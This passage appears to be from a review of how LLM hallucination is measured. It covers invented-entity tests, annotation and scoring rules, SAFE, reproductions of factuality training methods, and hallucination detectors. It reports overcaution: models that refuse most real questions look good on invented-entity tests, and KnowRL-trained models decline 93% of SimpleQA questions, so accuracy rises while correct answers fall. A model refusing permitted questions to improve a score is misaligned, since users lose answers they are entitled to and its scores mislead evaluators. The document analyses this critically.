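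Names become more ambiguous as entities become rarer. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and Braslavski and colleagues counted 3,293 river names shared by more than one river. If a test question is about the Colorado River in Argentina and the model describes the one in Arizona, an automatic grader may count accurate statements as hallucinations.

### Entities that do not exist

Some tests go beyond obscure entities and ask about invented ones. Bang and colleagues included two in HalluLens. The first recombines parts of real names into 8,000 imaginary animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as "Penapis lusitanica". The second uses language models to invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, and a web search to check that they don't exist. A model fails if it writes as though the thing were real.

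These tests are easy to build, and new names are unlikely to be in the training data, but a model can pass by refusing every question. HalluLens also has 5,000 short questions about real Wikipedia pages, which help identify models that do this.

| Model | Declined real questions | Answered real questions correctly | Accepted invented species and medicines | Accepted invented businesses, events and products |
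|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 19.0 | 60.5 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0 | 39.8 | 66.9 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 52.6 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 | 17.3 | 94.7 | 78.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B looks far more trustworthy than GPT-4o on invented entities, but it also declined 83% of the questions about real entities and got only 9% right. Across the 13 models Bang and colleagues tested, the rate of rejecting invented entities (averaged over the two tests) had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the rate of declining questions about real ones, but only 0.05 with the rate of answering those questions correctly. Thirteen models are too few for precise correlations, but these tests clearly measure willingness to abstain at least as much as knowledge. Google's Gemma models refused to discuss any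 medicine, real or invented, so their results on invented medicines reflected the company's policy on medical advice.

Refusals can also hide how popularity affects results for real entities. Llama-3.1-405B refused more often as the Wikipedia pages became more obscure, and its hallucination rate stayed fairly steady. GPT-4o rarely refused, and its hallucination rate rose. HalluHard's experiment with short questions showed that passing a test on invented names doesn't guarantee good behaviour on obscure real ones.

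### Whether the gap persists in current models

Models still answer more accurately about famous entities than about obscure ones, though the gap is smaller than in 2022 and may have a different cause. *ShadowBench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered more than 98% of direct questions about the most famous entities correctly. For niche entities in entertainment, the best models reached about 78%. When the questions hid the entity's name, accuracy on the niche group fell by a further 20.6% for GPT-5.4 and 16.7% for Sonnet 4.6, so whether these models recall a fact they appear to know can depend on a particular cue.

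The older explanation for models' errors on rare facts was that they had never learned them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when shown the preceding passage, and as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but, without extra reasoning, could not recall 25% to 33%. The gap between popular and rare facts was a few percentage points for storage and often more than 25 for recall.

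The strict definition of "known" probably widens the second gap. If a model answered 95% of questions about popular facts and 85% about rare ones correctly, and its errors were independent, it would get all four questions right for 81% of popular facts and 52% of rare ones. A 10-point gap on single questions would become a 29-point gap in facts counted as known. Still, the high storage figures are evidence against the idea that current models lack most rare facts, at least those on Wikipedia.

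Kandpal and colleagues' forecast about size now looks too pessimistic as well. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests obscure facts with several verified answers, and the three strongest models gave at least one of those answers more than 97% of the time. One of the three, Kimi K3, has more than a trillion parameters, a tiny fraction of the forecast's quintillion. But all three gave a complete answer only about half the time. The results have no comparison group of famous facts, so they don't measure the popularity gap.

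The popularity gap narrows when models reason before answering. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, with some of the largest gains on rare facts. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete answers by 14 points. Tests run with reasoning switched off will therefore tend to overstate the popularity gap that users of reasoning models face.

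## How much do labelling and scoring rules change the result?

Researchers can test a finding about truthfulness by changing the questions. They can also keep a model's answers the same and change only the annotation scheme, which sets what unit receives a label, which labels exist, what counts as evidence and who decides.

Suppose a model writes this about Ada Lindholm, the invented botanist from the FActScore example: "Ada Lindholm was a Swedish botanist who taught at Lund. She lectured there for thirty years. Lund University dates from 1666. She won a medal for her work on mosses in 1962." Her Wikipedia page confirms her nationality, her profession and her teaching at Lund. The university's website confirms that she lectured there for thirty years, and no source mentions the medal.

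Scheme A accepts only the person's Wikipedia page as evidence, drops repeated claims and counts irrelevant ones against the model. Scheme B accepts any web page and credits every supported claim.

| Claim | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| Lindholm was Swedish | Supported | Supported |
| Lindholm was a botanist | Supported | Supported |
| Lindholm taught at Lund | Supported | Supported |
| Lindholm lectured at Lund | Repeat, dropped | Supported |
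| Lindholm lectured for thirty years | Not supported | Supported |
| Lund University dates from 1666 | Irrelevant | Supported |
| Lindholm won a medal in 1962 | Not supported | Not supported |
| Score | 3 of 6 (50%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |

Both schemes resemble real ones. FActScore's human annotators accepted only Wikipedia and counted irrelevant facts against the model, while VeriScore searches the web and credits any supported claim.

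Other rules would change the score more. It would be 0% if one unsupported claim made the whole response a hallucination, and 100% if only contradicted claims counted as errors, because nothing contradicts the claim about the medal. Labelling whole responses also penalises longer ones. If each claim had an independent 4% chance of being wrong, a response with 5 claims would have an 18% chance of containing an error, and one with 25 claims would have a 64% chance.

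### Marking the wrong words

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of hallucination detectors and the benchmarks that test them, express the general point as a formula. The score of a detector d on a benchmark B is

S(d; B) = average over B of μ( Π( d(x, y, E) ), ℓ )

where x is the prompt, y the model's response, E the available evidence and ℓ the benchmark's label. Π converts the detector's output into the form that the benchmark requires, for instance by combining verdicts on single claims into one verdict on the response. The metric μ then compares the result with the label. Everything here except d depends at least partly on the benchmark, so the score describes the detector and the benchmark together. Two scores are comparable only if the examples, labels, units, conversion steps and metrics are similar enough.

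*Mycelium* shows the effect of scoring rules most clearly with spans, the stretches of text that contain an error. Suppose a model writes that a museum "opened in 1931" when it opened in 1951. One person marks "1931" and another marks "opened in 1931". Both have found the mistake, but their agreement score is 0 under a metric that requires identical boundaries, 0.44 under one that measures shared characters, and 1 under one that checks only whether the first span lies inside the second.

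Mu-SHROOM, a collection of model outputs with marked hallucinations, keeps each annotator's spans separately. Belikova and Rykov used 154 English outputs with 1,665 sets of spans, about eleven per output. They treated one person's spans as if a detector had produced them and scored them against two references built from everyone else's spans. The narrow reference contained only the characters that a majority of the others had marked, while the broad one contained every character that at least one of them had marked.

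| Metric | What earns credit | Narrow reference | Broad reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | Identical boundaries | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| DetEval-1D | Covering at least 80% of a reference span | 0.574 | 0.239 |
| Character IoU | Shared characters, out of all those marked | 0.561 | 0.462 |
| CLEval-1D | Covered characters, less a penalty for splits | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| Character F1 | Shared characters | 0.653 | 0.568 |
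| Span Coverage F1 | Lying wholly inside a reference span | 0.410 | 0.750 |

Against the broad reference, the same people's spans score from 0.071 to 0.750. Exact matches are rare there partly because combining many people's spans produces boundaries that no single person chose. But individuals also choose different boundaries from one another. In 22.3% of the 6,280 pairs of annotators who marked different text, one person's spans lay inside the other's.

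Span Coverage F1 is Belikova and Rykov's own metric, and the only one that rises with the broader reference. It is also easy to exploit, because marking a single character inside each reference span earns a perfect score while covering only 3.1% of the marked text on average. The score of 0.750 is therefore poor evidence that people locate errors well. Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting the metric alongside one that measures overlap.

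The human scores are also a baseline for judging detectors. A detector with an exact-match score of 0.29 against the majority would be doing about as well as a typical annotator, even though 0.29 looks like a failing score.

### Splitting a response into claims

Claim-based scores depend on how a person, or more often a language model, splits the text into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was English and was not a food critic. If the splitter produces four claims (mathematician, philosopher, food critic, French), the sentence scores 50%. If it produces two ("a French mathematician" and "a philosopher and food critic"), each contains an error and the score is 0%. If it extracts only "a mathematician", the score is 100%.

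Wanner and colleagues took biographies that twelve models had written of 500 people and split them into claims in seven ways, leaving the rest of the FActScore method unchanged. Across the seven methods, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 43.5, the average score from 24.1% to 35.3%, and GPT-4's score from 35.6% to 56.1%.

Most of that range comes from one bad splitter, which relied on a grammatical parser. It turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil", and only 86% of its claims followed from the sentence they came from, compared with 94% to 98% for the others. Without it, the average ranges only from 33.0% to 35.3% and GPT-4's score from 51.1% to 56.1%. GPT-4 ranked first with the other six splitters and third with the parser. Reasonable splitters therefore seem to change a score by a few points and leave the same model in first place, at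 least for biographies, the only kind of text in the study.

Splitting responses into claims adds noise even when the splitter stays the same. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses.

The requested length matters too, because longer answers contain more claims to split. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. Precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of things other than people, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The experiments give little support to Min and colleagues' suggestion that early mistakes lead to later ones. After a deliberately false first sentence, the rest of the biography was 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after the original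 one. Precision dropped more when the model kept writing on one topic than when it covered several, which suggests that it runs out of facts it can state reliably.

### SAFE and the question of who is right

A claim can fail a fact-check because it is false or because the evidence is incomplete. Zhao, Liu and colleagues checked a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that included the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's Wikipedia page does not mention this, so FActScore marks the claim as unsupported, although the film's page would confirm it.

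Google DeepMind tried to solve this problem in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. It released SAFE with LongFact, a set of thousands of fact-seeking questions on 38 topics, generated with GPT-4, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*. SAFE uses a language model to split a response into facts, rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone, and discard those irrelevant to the question. The model then writes Google queries for each remaining fact (five by default) and decides whether the results support it.

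The researchers compared SAFE with human labels on about 16,000 facts. According to VentureBeat, the two agreed 72% of the time, and in a sample of 100 disagreements SAFE was right in 76. The researchers judged this by checking the 100 facts themselves with full internet access. The human labels came from the FActScore project, whose annotators could use only Wikipedia.

That difference makes the 76% hard to interpret. An annotator told to use only Wikipedia should mark a true claim as unsupported if Wikipedia omits it. The researchers then judged the claim using the whole web, so they counted that annotator as wrong for following the instructions. Some of the 76 cases must be real human mistakes, but the comparison can't separate them from disagreements caused by the different evidence allowed.

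If SAFE and the annotators were both right whenever they agreed, SAFE would be correct on about 93% of all facts and the annotators on at most 79%. The 93% figure looks too high. Zhao, Liu and colleagues had three people check 786 facts from biographies with full internet access and took the majority view as correct. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84.5% of facts and FActScore's automatic method on 70.0%. Their method, which tries one Wikipedia page first and runs a single web search only if that fails, reached 89.3%. It was also about seven times cheaper than SAFE, which cost roughly $0.49 and took 28.7 minutes per response. Because they designed the method that scored highest, another team should repeat the test.

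The DeepMind paper called SAFE's performance "superhuman". According to BTW Media, the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that this might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, rather than an expert fact-checker. The objection seems fair, since nobody in the comparison was working as a professional fact-checker with unrestricted sources.

The effect extends beyond biographies to medical answers. *MedScore* (2025), which tests ways of splitting and checking such answers, reports that the choice of verification method greatly changes the score.

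### Five training methods, rebuilt

If scoring rules matter this much, a training method may look successful mainly because of the rules its creators used. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues tested this by rebuilding five methods meant to make models more factual: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. No base model or test set appeared in all five original papers.

They first tried to reproduce each method in its own setting. None of the five reproduced completely.

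| Method | Published result | Rebuilt result |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography score 5.6 points above ordinary training | 2.6 points above |
| FactAlign | Long-answer score up 24.8 points | Down 2.6 when retrained; up 2.7 with the creators' own released model |
| KnowRL | SimpleQA accuracy up from 1.9% to 4.6% | Up from 2.0% to 5.7% with the released model |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision up from 25.9% to 47.1% | Up from 35.8% to 36.9% |
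| FAITH, without its retrieval stage | Precision up 1.2 points | Up 0.3 points |

Some of these comparisons are unfair to the original methods. The team trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and retrained FactAlign without the general-purpose data in the original recipe. The FactAlign paper had already reported that the method brought no gain without that data.

KnowRL's result reproduced, but the accuracy measure leaves out refusals. Of 500 SimpleQA questions, the original model declined 10.2% and answered nine of the remaining 449 correctly, an accuracy of 2.0%. The trained model declined 93.0% and answered two of the remaining 35 correctly, an accuracy of 5.7%. The score nearly tripled even though the number of correct answers fell by seven.

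KnowRL's reward helps to explain such behaviour. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. A model with probability p of being right can therefore expect

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

points from answering, which is better than refusing only if p is above two thirds. On questions as hard as SimpleQA's, a small model should nearly always refuse. Training doesn't always push it that far. Four of the team's own runs ended with refusals on at least 97% of training questions, but a run that followed the paper's full recipe kept them at about 0.2%.

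In the second part of the study, the team applied all five methods to one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ran the same four tests on each version. Two tests used short questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA. The other two used FActScore's biography prompts and Alpaca-Fact, a set of general requests for factual information, with VeriScore grading the answers. All columns below except the fourth are percentages.

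| Version | SimpleQA, correct | TruthfulQA, correct | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Precision without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 41.6 | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 42.4 | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 43.5 | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 40.3 | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 17.0 | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 |

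Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant, both on biographies with irrelevant claims removed. FAITH's precision rose, but only because its biographies averaged three words. FactGRPO's F1@K, VeriScore's combination of precision and the number of supported claims, rose slightly from 0.325 to 0.342. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lost about 18 points and FAITH about 25.

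### How the scoring moved the results

Amatya and colleagues then changed how the same answers were scored. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. In one case, the model was asked for a biography of a garden designer called Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. FactGRPO's reward gave this answer 0.93 out of 1 for factuality and 0 for relevance, but relevance had so little weight that it hardly affected the total. VeriScore also credited bare song titles as claims, and credited "was a community leader" twice because one copy read "an community leader".

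Checking claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points. The untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. FLAME and FactGRPO scored below the untrained model with web search but above it with Wikipedia, and FactGRPO's lead was significant. A researcher who had checked claims only against Wikipedia could have reported that FactGRPO works.

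The other choices mattered too:

- F1@K depends on K, the median claim count, which changes with the set of models under test. For the untrained model's biographies, F1@K is 0.442 with K at 5 and 0.331 with K at 29. FactGRPO's one significant gain disappears if K rises from 20 to 23.
- Most of FAITH's answers to Alpaca-Fact contain no checkable claim. Counting those as zero gives a precision of 10.1%, and leaving them out gives 78.1%.
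- Replacing GPT-4o with another LLM judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%, but the large losses for FactGRPO and FAITH remained.

By comparison, FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO all scored within 1.3 points of the untrained model on biography precision. Training can have larger effects, as the losses on TruthfulQA show.

To check how reliable the labels were, two authors independently labelled 300 claims, seeing the search results but not VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on whether the web evidence supported the claim in 78% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and runs from 0 (chance level) to 1 (perfect agreement), was only 0.50. When the two agreed, VeriScore gave the same verdict 84% of the time. This doesn't show that VeriScore is more reliable than a person, because the 84% excludes the claims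 on which the two people disagreed, which were presumably the hardest.

Most of VeriScore's mistakes were rejections of claims it should have accepted. Where both people agreed on the label, it was correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If those rates held for every biography claim, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to a true figure of about 57%. This estimate is rough because the 300 claims were chosen to balance the labels, not to represent all claims. The relevance filter also tended to remove claims it should have kept. It was correct for 99% of the claims it kept and 55% of those it removed, so the true effect of irrelevant claims is probably smaller than the reported 4 to 15 points.

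The study is better evidence about scoring than about the five methods. The shared comparison used one model with 8 billion parameters, trained small add-on modules instead of the whole network, and ran each method once, often on a smaller budget than the original. A larger model or longer training might have produced clear gains. The study does establish that a gain of a few points under one set of rules is weak evidence that a model has become more factual.

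### Word overlap and human judgement

Tests with short answers avoid the problem of splitting, but they still need a rule for deciding whether an answer matches the reference. Many studies of hallucination detectors use ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, then combines that sequence's share of the answer (P) with its share of the reference (R) as 2PR/(P + R). A common rule labels an answer a hallucination if its score is below 0.3.

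If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", one word of six matches. Precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and the score is 0.29, so the rule labels a correct answer as a hallucination. If the reference is "14 March 1879" and the model writes "14 March 1897", two words of three match, so the score is 0.67 and the rule accepts the wrong date.

*The Illusion of Progress* compared this rule with human judgement on 200 answers from a Mistral model to NQ-Open questions. Three people judged each answer, and the published precision and recall imply that they found 70 hallucinations. ROUGE flagged 167 answers, 67 of them correctly. GPT-4o mini, used as an LLM judge, flagged 91, also 67 of them correctly. The published agreement scores, 0.142 for ROUGE and 0.723 for GPT-4o mini, are consistent with Cohen's kappa and correspond to raw agreement with the human labels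 of about 48% and 86%.

These figures exaggerate ROUGE's weakness in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the 200 answers to include many on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. On the full datasets, with the judge's labels taken as correct, ROUGE separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.88 for a Llama model and 0.83 for Mistral. It did better than all four alternatives tested, including BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of exact words. The main problem is the fixed cut-off of 0.3, which almost any long answer fails.

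The choice of label can determine which detector appears to work. For Mistral on NQ-Open, a detector based on perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower figure; as a share of the higher figure, the drop is 31%. The detector that scored highest with ROUGE labels fell from 0.925 to 0.678 with the judge's, below semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers and now scored highest. Duplicating sentences in the answers, which added no information, raised perplexity's AUROC with ROUGE labels from 0.852 to as much as 0.964. The changes were smaller for the Llama model, where perplexity's AUROC fell by less than 0.01 on the same questions.

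### Whether automatic metrics agree with people

ROUGE is one of many automatic metrics. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of metric on four datasets and 37 models. They checked the metrics' accuracy against existing labels in two datasets, HaluEval and Begin. Begin contains dialogue responses, divided here into three parts, with human judgements of whether a source supports each response. Chance is about 0.5 throughout the table, though the scores for Critic and GPT-4 use a different formula.

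| Dataset | Critic (classifier trained on dialogue) | GPT-4 as judge | UniEval consistency (trained evaluator) | K-BERTScore (similarity to the source) | Q² (compares answers to generated questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Begin, TC | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Begin, WoW | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
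| HaluEval, questions | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that only GPT-4 consistently agrees with human judgements. However, the two HaluEval rows mainly test whether a metric can find errors that ChatGPT planted. On the three Begin rows, Critic averages 0.78 and GPT-4 0.77. Critic has the advantage of having been trained on similar dialogue, and it drops to chance on HaluEval. GPT-4 is therefore the safer choice for unfamiliar material, but it is not clearly closer to human judgement where a specialised classifier exists.

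Some of the better scores mean very little. On two parts of Begin, the consistency evaluator and K-BERTScore labelled every response a hallucination. Most of those responses were hallucinations, so both metrics were usually right and appeared to agree with better metrics.

The choice of metric also affects conclusions about models. Across the 37 models, only the scores GPT-4 assigned improved consistently with model size on both of the datasets used for that comparison. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which made them look worse than their rivals under K-BERTScore and better under Critic and GPT-4.

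In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) reached a similar conclusion with five more recent metrics on eleven datasets. The metrics were inconsistent with one another and often misestimated a system's overall performance. They were also biased against responses that paraphrased the source heavily or drew on distant parts of it. A model that copies sentences may therefore score higher than one that paraphrases the same facts.

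### Errors and differences of definition

When two labels conflict, one may be a mistake, or the labellers may be applying different definitions. One way to tell is to have the labellers work separately from the same evidence and written rules, then discuss their differences. A disagreement that discussion settles probably came from an oversight, while one that persists probably means the definition is unclear or contested.

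*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used much the same procedure with 660 summaries by ten models. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, looked for content that the source passage did not support. They could label it unwanted, benign (true or sensible) or questionable (people might reasonably disagree).

Agreement in the first round was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion, it reached 0.748 for summaries that were either clean or clearly bad, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Much of the early disagreement therefore came from oversights, even among specialists. Some of the increase may also have come from people yielding to others, though the instructions encouraged them to keep their own views. When questionable cases counted as a separate category, agreement was only 0.58, and more careful labelling would probably not have raised it much.

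The definition of hallucination also changed the ranking. When only unwanted content counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet hallucinated in 49.2% of summaries and ranked fourth of ten. Including questionable content raised its rate to 62.3% and put it fifth. Including benign content as well raised the rate to 83.6% and put the model joint seventh, because its summaries often included true information that was not in the passage. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo also swapped first and second place. All these rates are much higher than normal because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.

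By this standard, several disagreements between automatic scores and people are plain errors, which better tools can fix. No reasonable definition counts "The capital of France is Paris" as a hallucination or "Rights are civil" as a claim about somebody's life. VeriScore is also wrong when it rejects a claim that its own search results support, and Amatya and colleagues' audit suggests that this is common.

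Disagreements over refusals, irrelevant but true statements, benign additions and the exact boundaries of a span mostly reflect different definitions. The gap between results checked against Wikipedia and those checked against web search reflects both a difference in definition and a mistake. Limiting the evidence to Wikipedia is a legitimate rule, but calling every claim that Wikipedia doesn't support false is a mistake.

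Labels that people agreed on can also be wrong. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, from the University of Washington, describes "audit-then-score", a procedure for checking research reports in which an automatic fact-checker that disagrees with the benchmark's label must submit evidence. This can correct labels that are wrong under the benchmark's own rules, but benchmark designers must separately decide whether a summary should lose marks for adding something true, and publish that rule with the score.

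## Do hallucination detectors work outside the datasets they were tested on?

A detector would be most useful on unlabelled answers, such as a chatbot's replies to users. Nearly all published scores come from labelled benchmarks, and *The Illusion of Progress* found that changing the labels alone can change which detector scores highest. New subjects, new kinds of error and new models could change the results further.

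### Four ways to detect a hallucination

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts detectors by how much access to the model they require. The least demanding ones need only text, and many of these, including SelfCheckGPT, compare several of the model's answers to the same question. If a model writes that a museum opened in 1931, then in 1951, then in 1948, the dates are probably guesses. This approach works on a chatbot whose inner workings are secret, but it is slow and misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

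Semantic entropy groups the repeated answers by meaning, so "1931" and "It opened in 1931" count as the same. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the score is

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Ten answers with the same meaning give a score of 0. If seven of the ten mean 1931, two mean 1951 and one means 1948, the score is 0.80. Fuller versions of the score also weight each answer by the probability the model gave it.

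Detectors based on the probabilities of tokens (words or parts of words), such as perplexity, don't require the model to generate extra answers. They treat a low average probability per token as a sign of uncertainty. A related method, self-evaluation, prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability the model assigns to "False".

Probes require access to the network's activations and usually a set of labelled examples. SAPLMA (2023) is a simple classifier trained on activations from correct and incorrect statements. MIND creates its training labels automatically. Because a probe learns from examples, it can also learn anything else that happens to separate the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

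### When the prompt contains the answer

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets using Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the detectors on eleven other models. They argue that four of the datasets (HaluEval, TruthfulQA, the medical set MedHallu and a set of legal questions) are seriously flawed because the prompt contains both the correct answer and the false one. A detector can then do well by comparing the texts, without picking up any sign that the model is unsure.

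To measure the problem, they built a control that scores how similar an answer's wording is to that of the correct answer, without using the language model. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. These scores show how easily the label can be predicted from the text when the correct answer is available, but they don't prove that any detector used this information. A second experiment, on their own probe, DRIFT, is better evidence. DRIFT tracks how activations change from layer to layer. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the supplied answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own. Part of that drop may come from replacing planted errors with natural ones.

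| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| HaMI (a probe using several sampled answers) | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Activation variance across repeated answers | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
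| Text-similarity control | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results only partly support their conclusion that flaws of this kind explain much of the field's reported progress. Of the 14 detectors from other research groups, 13 scored 0.58 or less on HaluEval even with the answers in the prompt. The high scores came from HaMI and five of the eight detectors the pair designed.

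The paper treats RAGTruth and HaluBench as free of the flaw. RAGTruth contains text that models wrote from supplied documents, and people marked the parts that the documents didn't support. The paper states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its table lists activation variance at 0.78 and another probe, PRISM, at 0.39. The other 19 methods with a score fell between 0.46 and 0.57. With 500 examples, a detector that guessed at random would usually score between 0.45 and 0.55, so most of these methods did little or no better than chance.

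The 0.91 on HaluBench is the paper's main evidence that probes can detect mistakes a model makes on its own, but it supports that claim only if HaluBench's answers were freely generated, and most were not. Two thirds of its 14,900 examples come from HaluEval, including HaluEval's planted errors. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), who built HaluBench, report in *Lynx* that another 4,000 come from four question-answering datasets on finance, Covid-19, biomedical research and general reading comprehension. Half of those 4,000 keep the original correct answer, and in the other half GPT-4o changed the answer slightly so that it contradicts the source. Only the 900 examples from RAGTruth, 6% of the total, contain answers that models wrote freely.

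The labels seem good, since human checkers agreed with them on 94% of a sample of 200 altered and unaltered answers. But the 0.91 mostly measures how well a probe separates original answers from altered or planted ones, and the text control's 0.77 suggests that wording alone can partly separate them. RAGTruth is the study's better test of natural mistakes, and the same two probes failed on it.

### Conflicting scores on RAGTruth

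Other researchers get much higher scores on RAGTruth. SAPLMA scored 0.46 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's test but between 0.70 and 0.78 in Li and colleagues', depending on the model. MIND scored 0.51 in the first test and between 0.63 and 0.84 in the second. A simple linear probe in Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski's *Grounding Probes* (2026) scored 0.88 to 0.89.

Rathmayr and colleagues' probe uses an "observer", a model that did not write the response. The observer reads the document, question and response once, and the probe classifies the observer's activations, averaged over the response. Asking the same observers directly whether the response was supported gave AUROCs of only 0.42 to 0.73, though with a single untuned prompt.

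The amount of training data probably explains much of the conflict. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 400 of their 500 RAGTruth examples, while DRIFT describes each example with 49,164 numbers. A classifier with that many inputs can memorise 400 examples without learning anything general. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 examples and compressed the activations to 512 numbers. Without compression, the probe on their largest observer scored 0.9995 on its training data but only 0.80 on new examples. Compression raised the score on new examples to 0.89. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, worked just as well.

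A detector can also score well on RAGTruth just by recognising which task a response comes from. The dataset mixes three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that responses from Llama-2-7B contained hallucinations in 86% of data-to-prose cases, 52% of question-answering cases and 46% of summaries. They tested a rule that called every data-to-prose response a hallucination and everything else correct. Its AUROC was 0.71, about the same as SAPLMA's 0.70 and close to the 0.73 to 0.75 of ReDeEP, the leading method at the time. ReDeEP compares how much a model relies on the document with how much it relies on its own memory.

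To see why mixing tasks has this effect, suppose 80 of 100 responses to one task are hallucinations, and 20 of 100 responses to another. A detector that can only tell the two tasks apart would have an AUROC of 0.80 on the combined set and 0.50 within each task. When Dubanowska and colleagues scored one version of ReDeEP on each task separately, its AUROC was 0.64 for questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for data-to-prose.

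Rathmayr and colleagues' probe passes the same check, scoring 0.86 to 0.88 on data-to-prose, 0.86 to 0.87 on questions and 0.77 to 0.84 on summaries. Probes can therefore work on RAGTruth, given thousands of labelled examples of the same kind. Li and colleagues report a single score for the whole dataset, so the shortcut may have helped the detectors in their test.

### Seventeen datasets under one procedure

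Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four models, two Llama and two Qwen. Each model wrote its own answer to each question, which avoids the problem of supplied answers, and GPT-4o mini labelled the answers. The table shows the detectors' AUROCs, averaged over the four models.

| Detector | Question answering | RAGTruth | Summaries | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
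| SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| MIND | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
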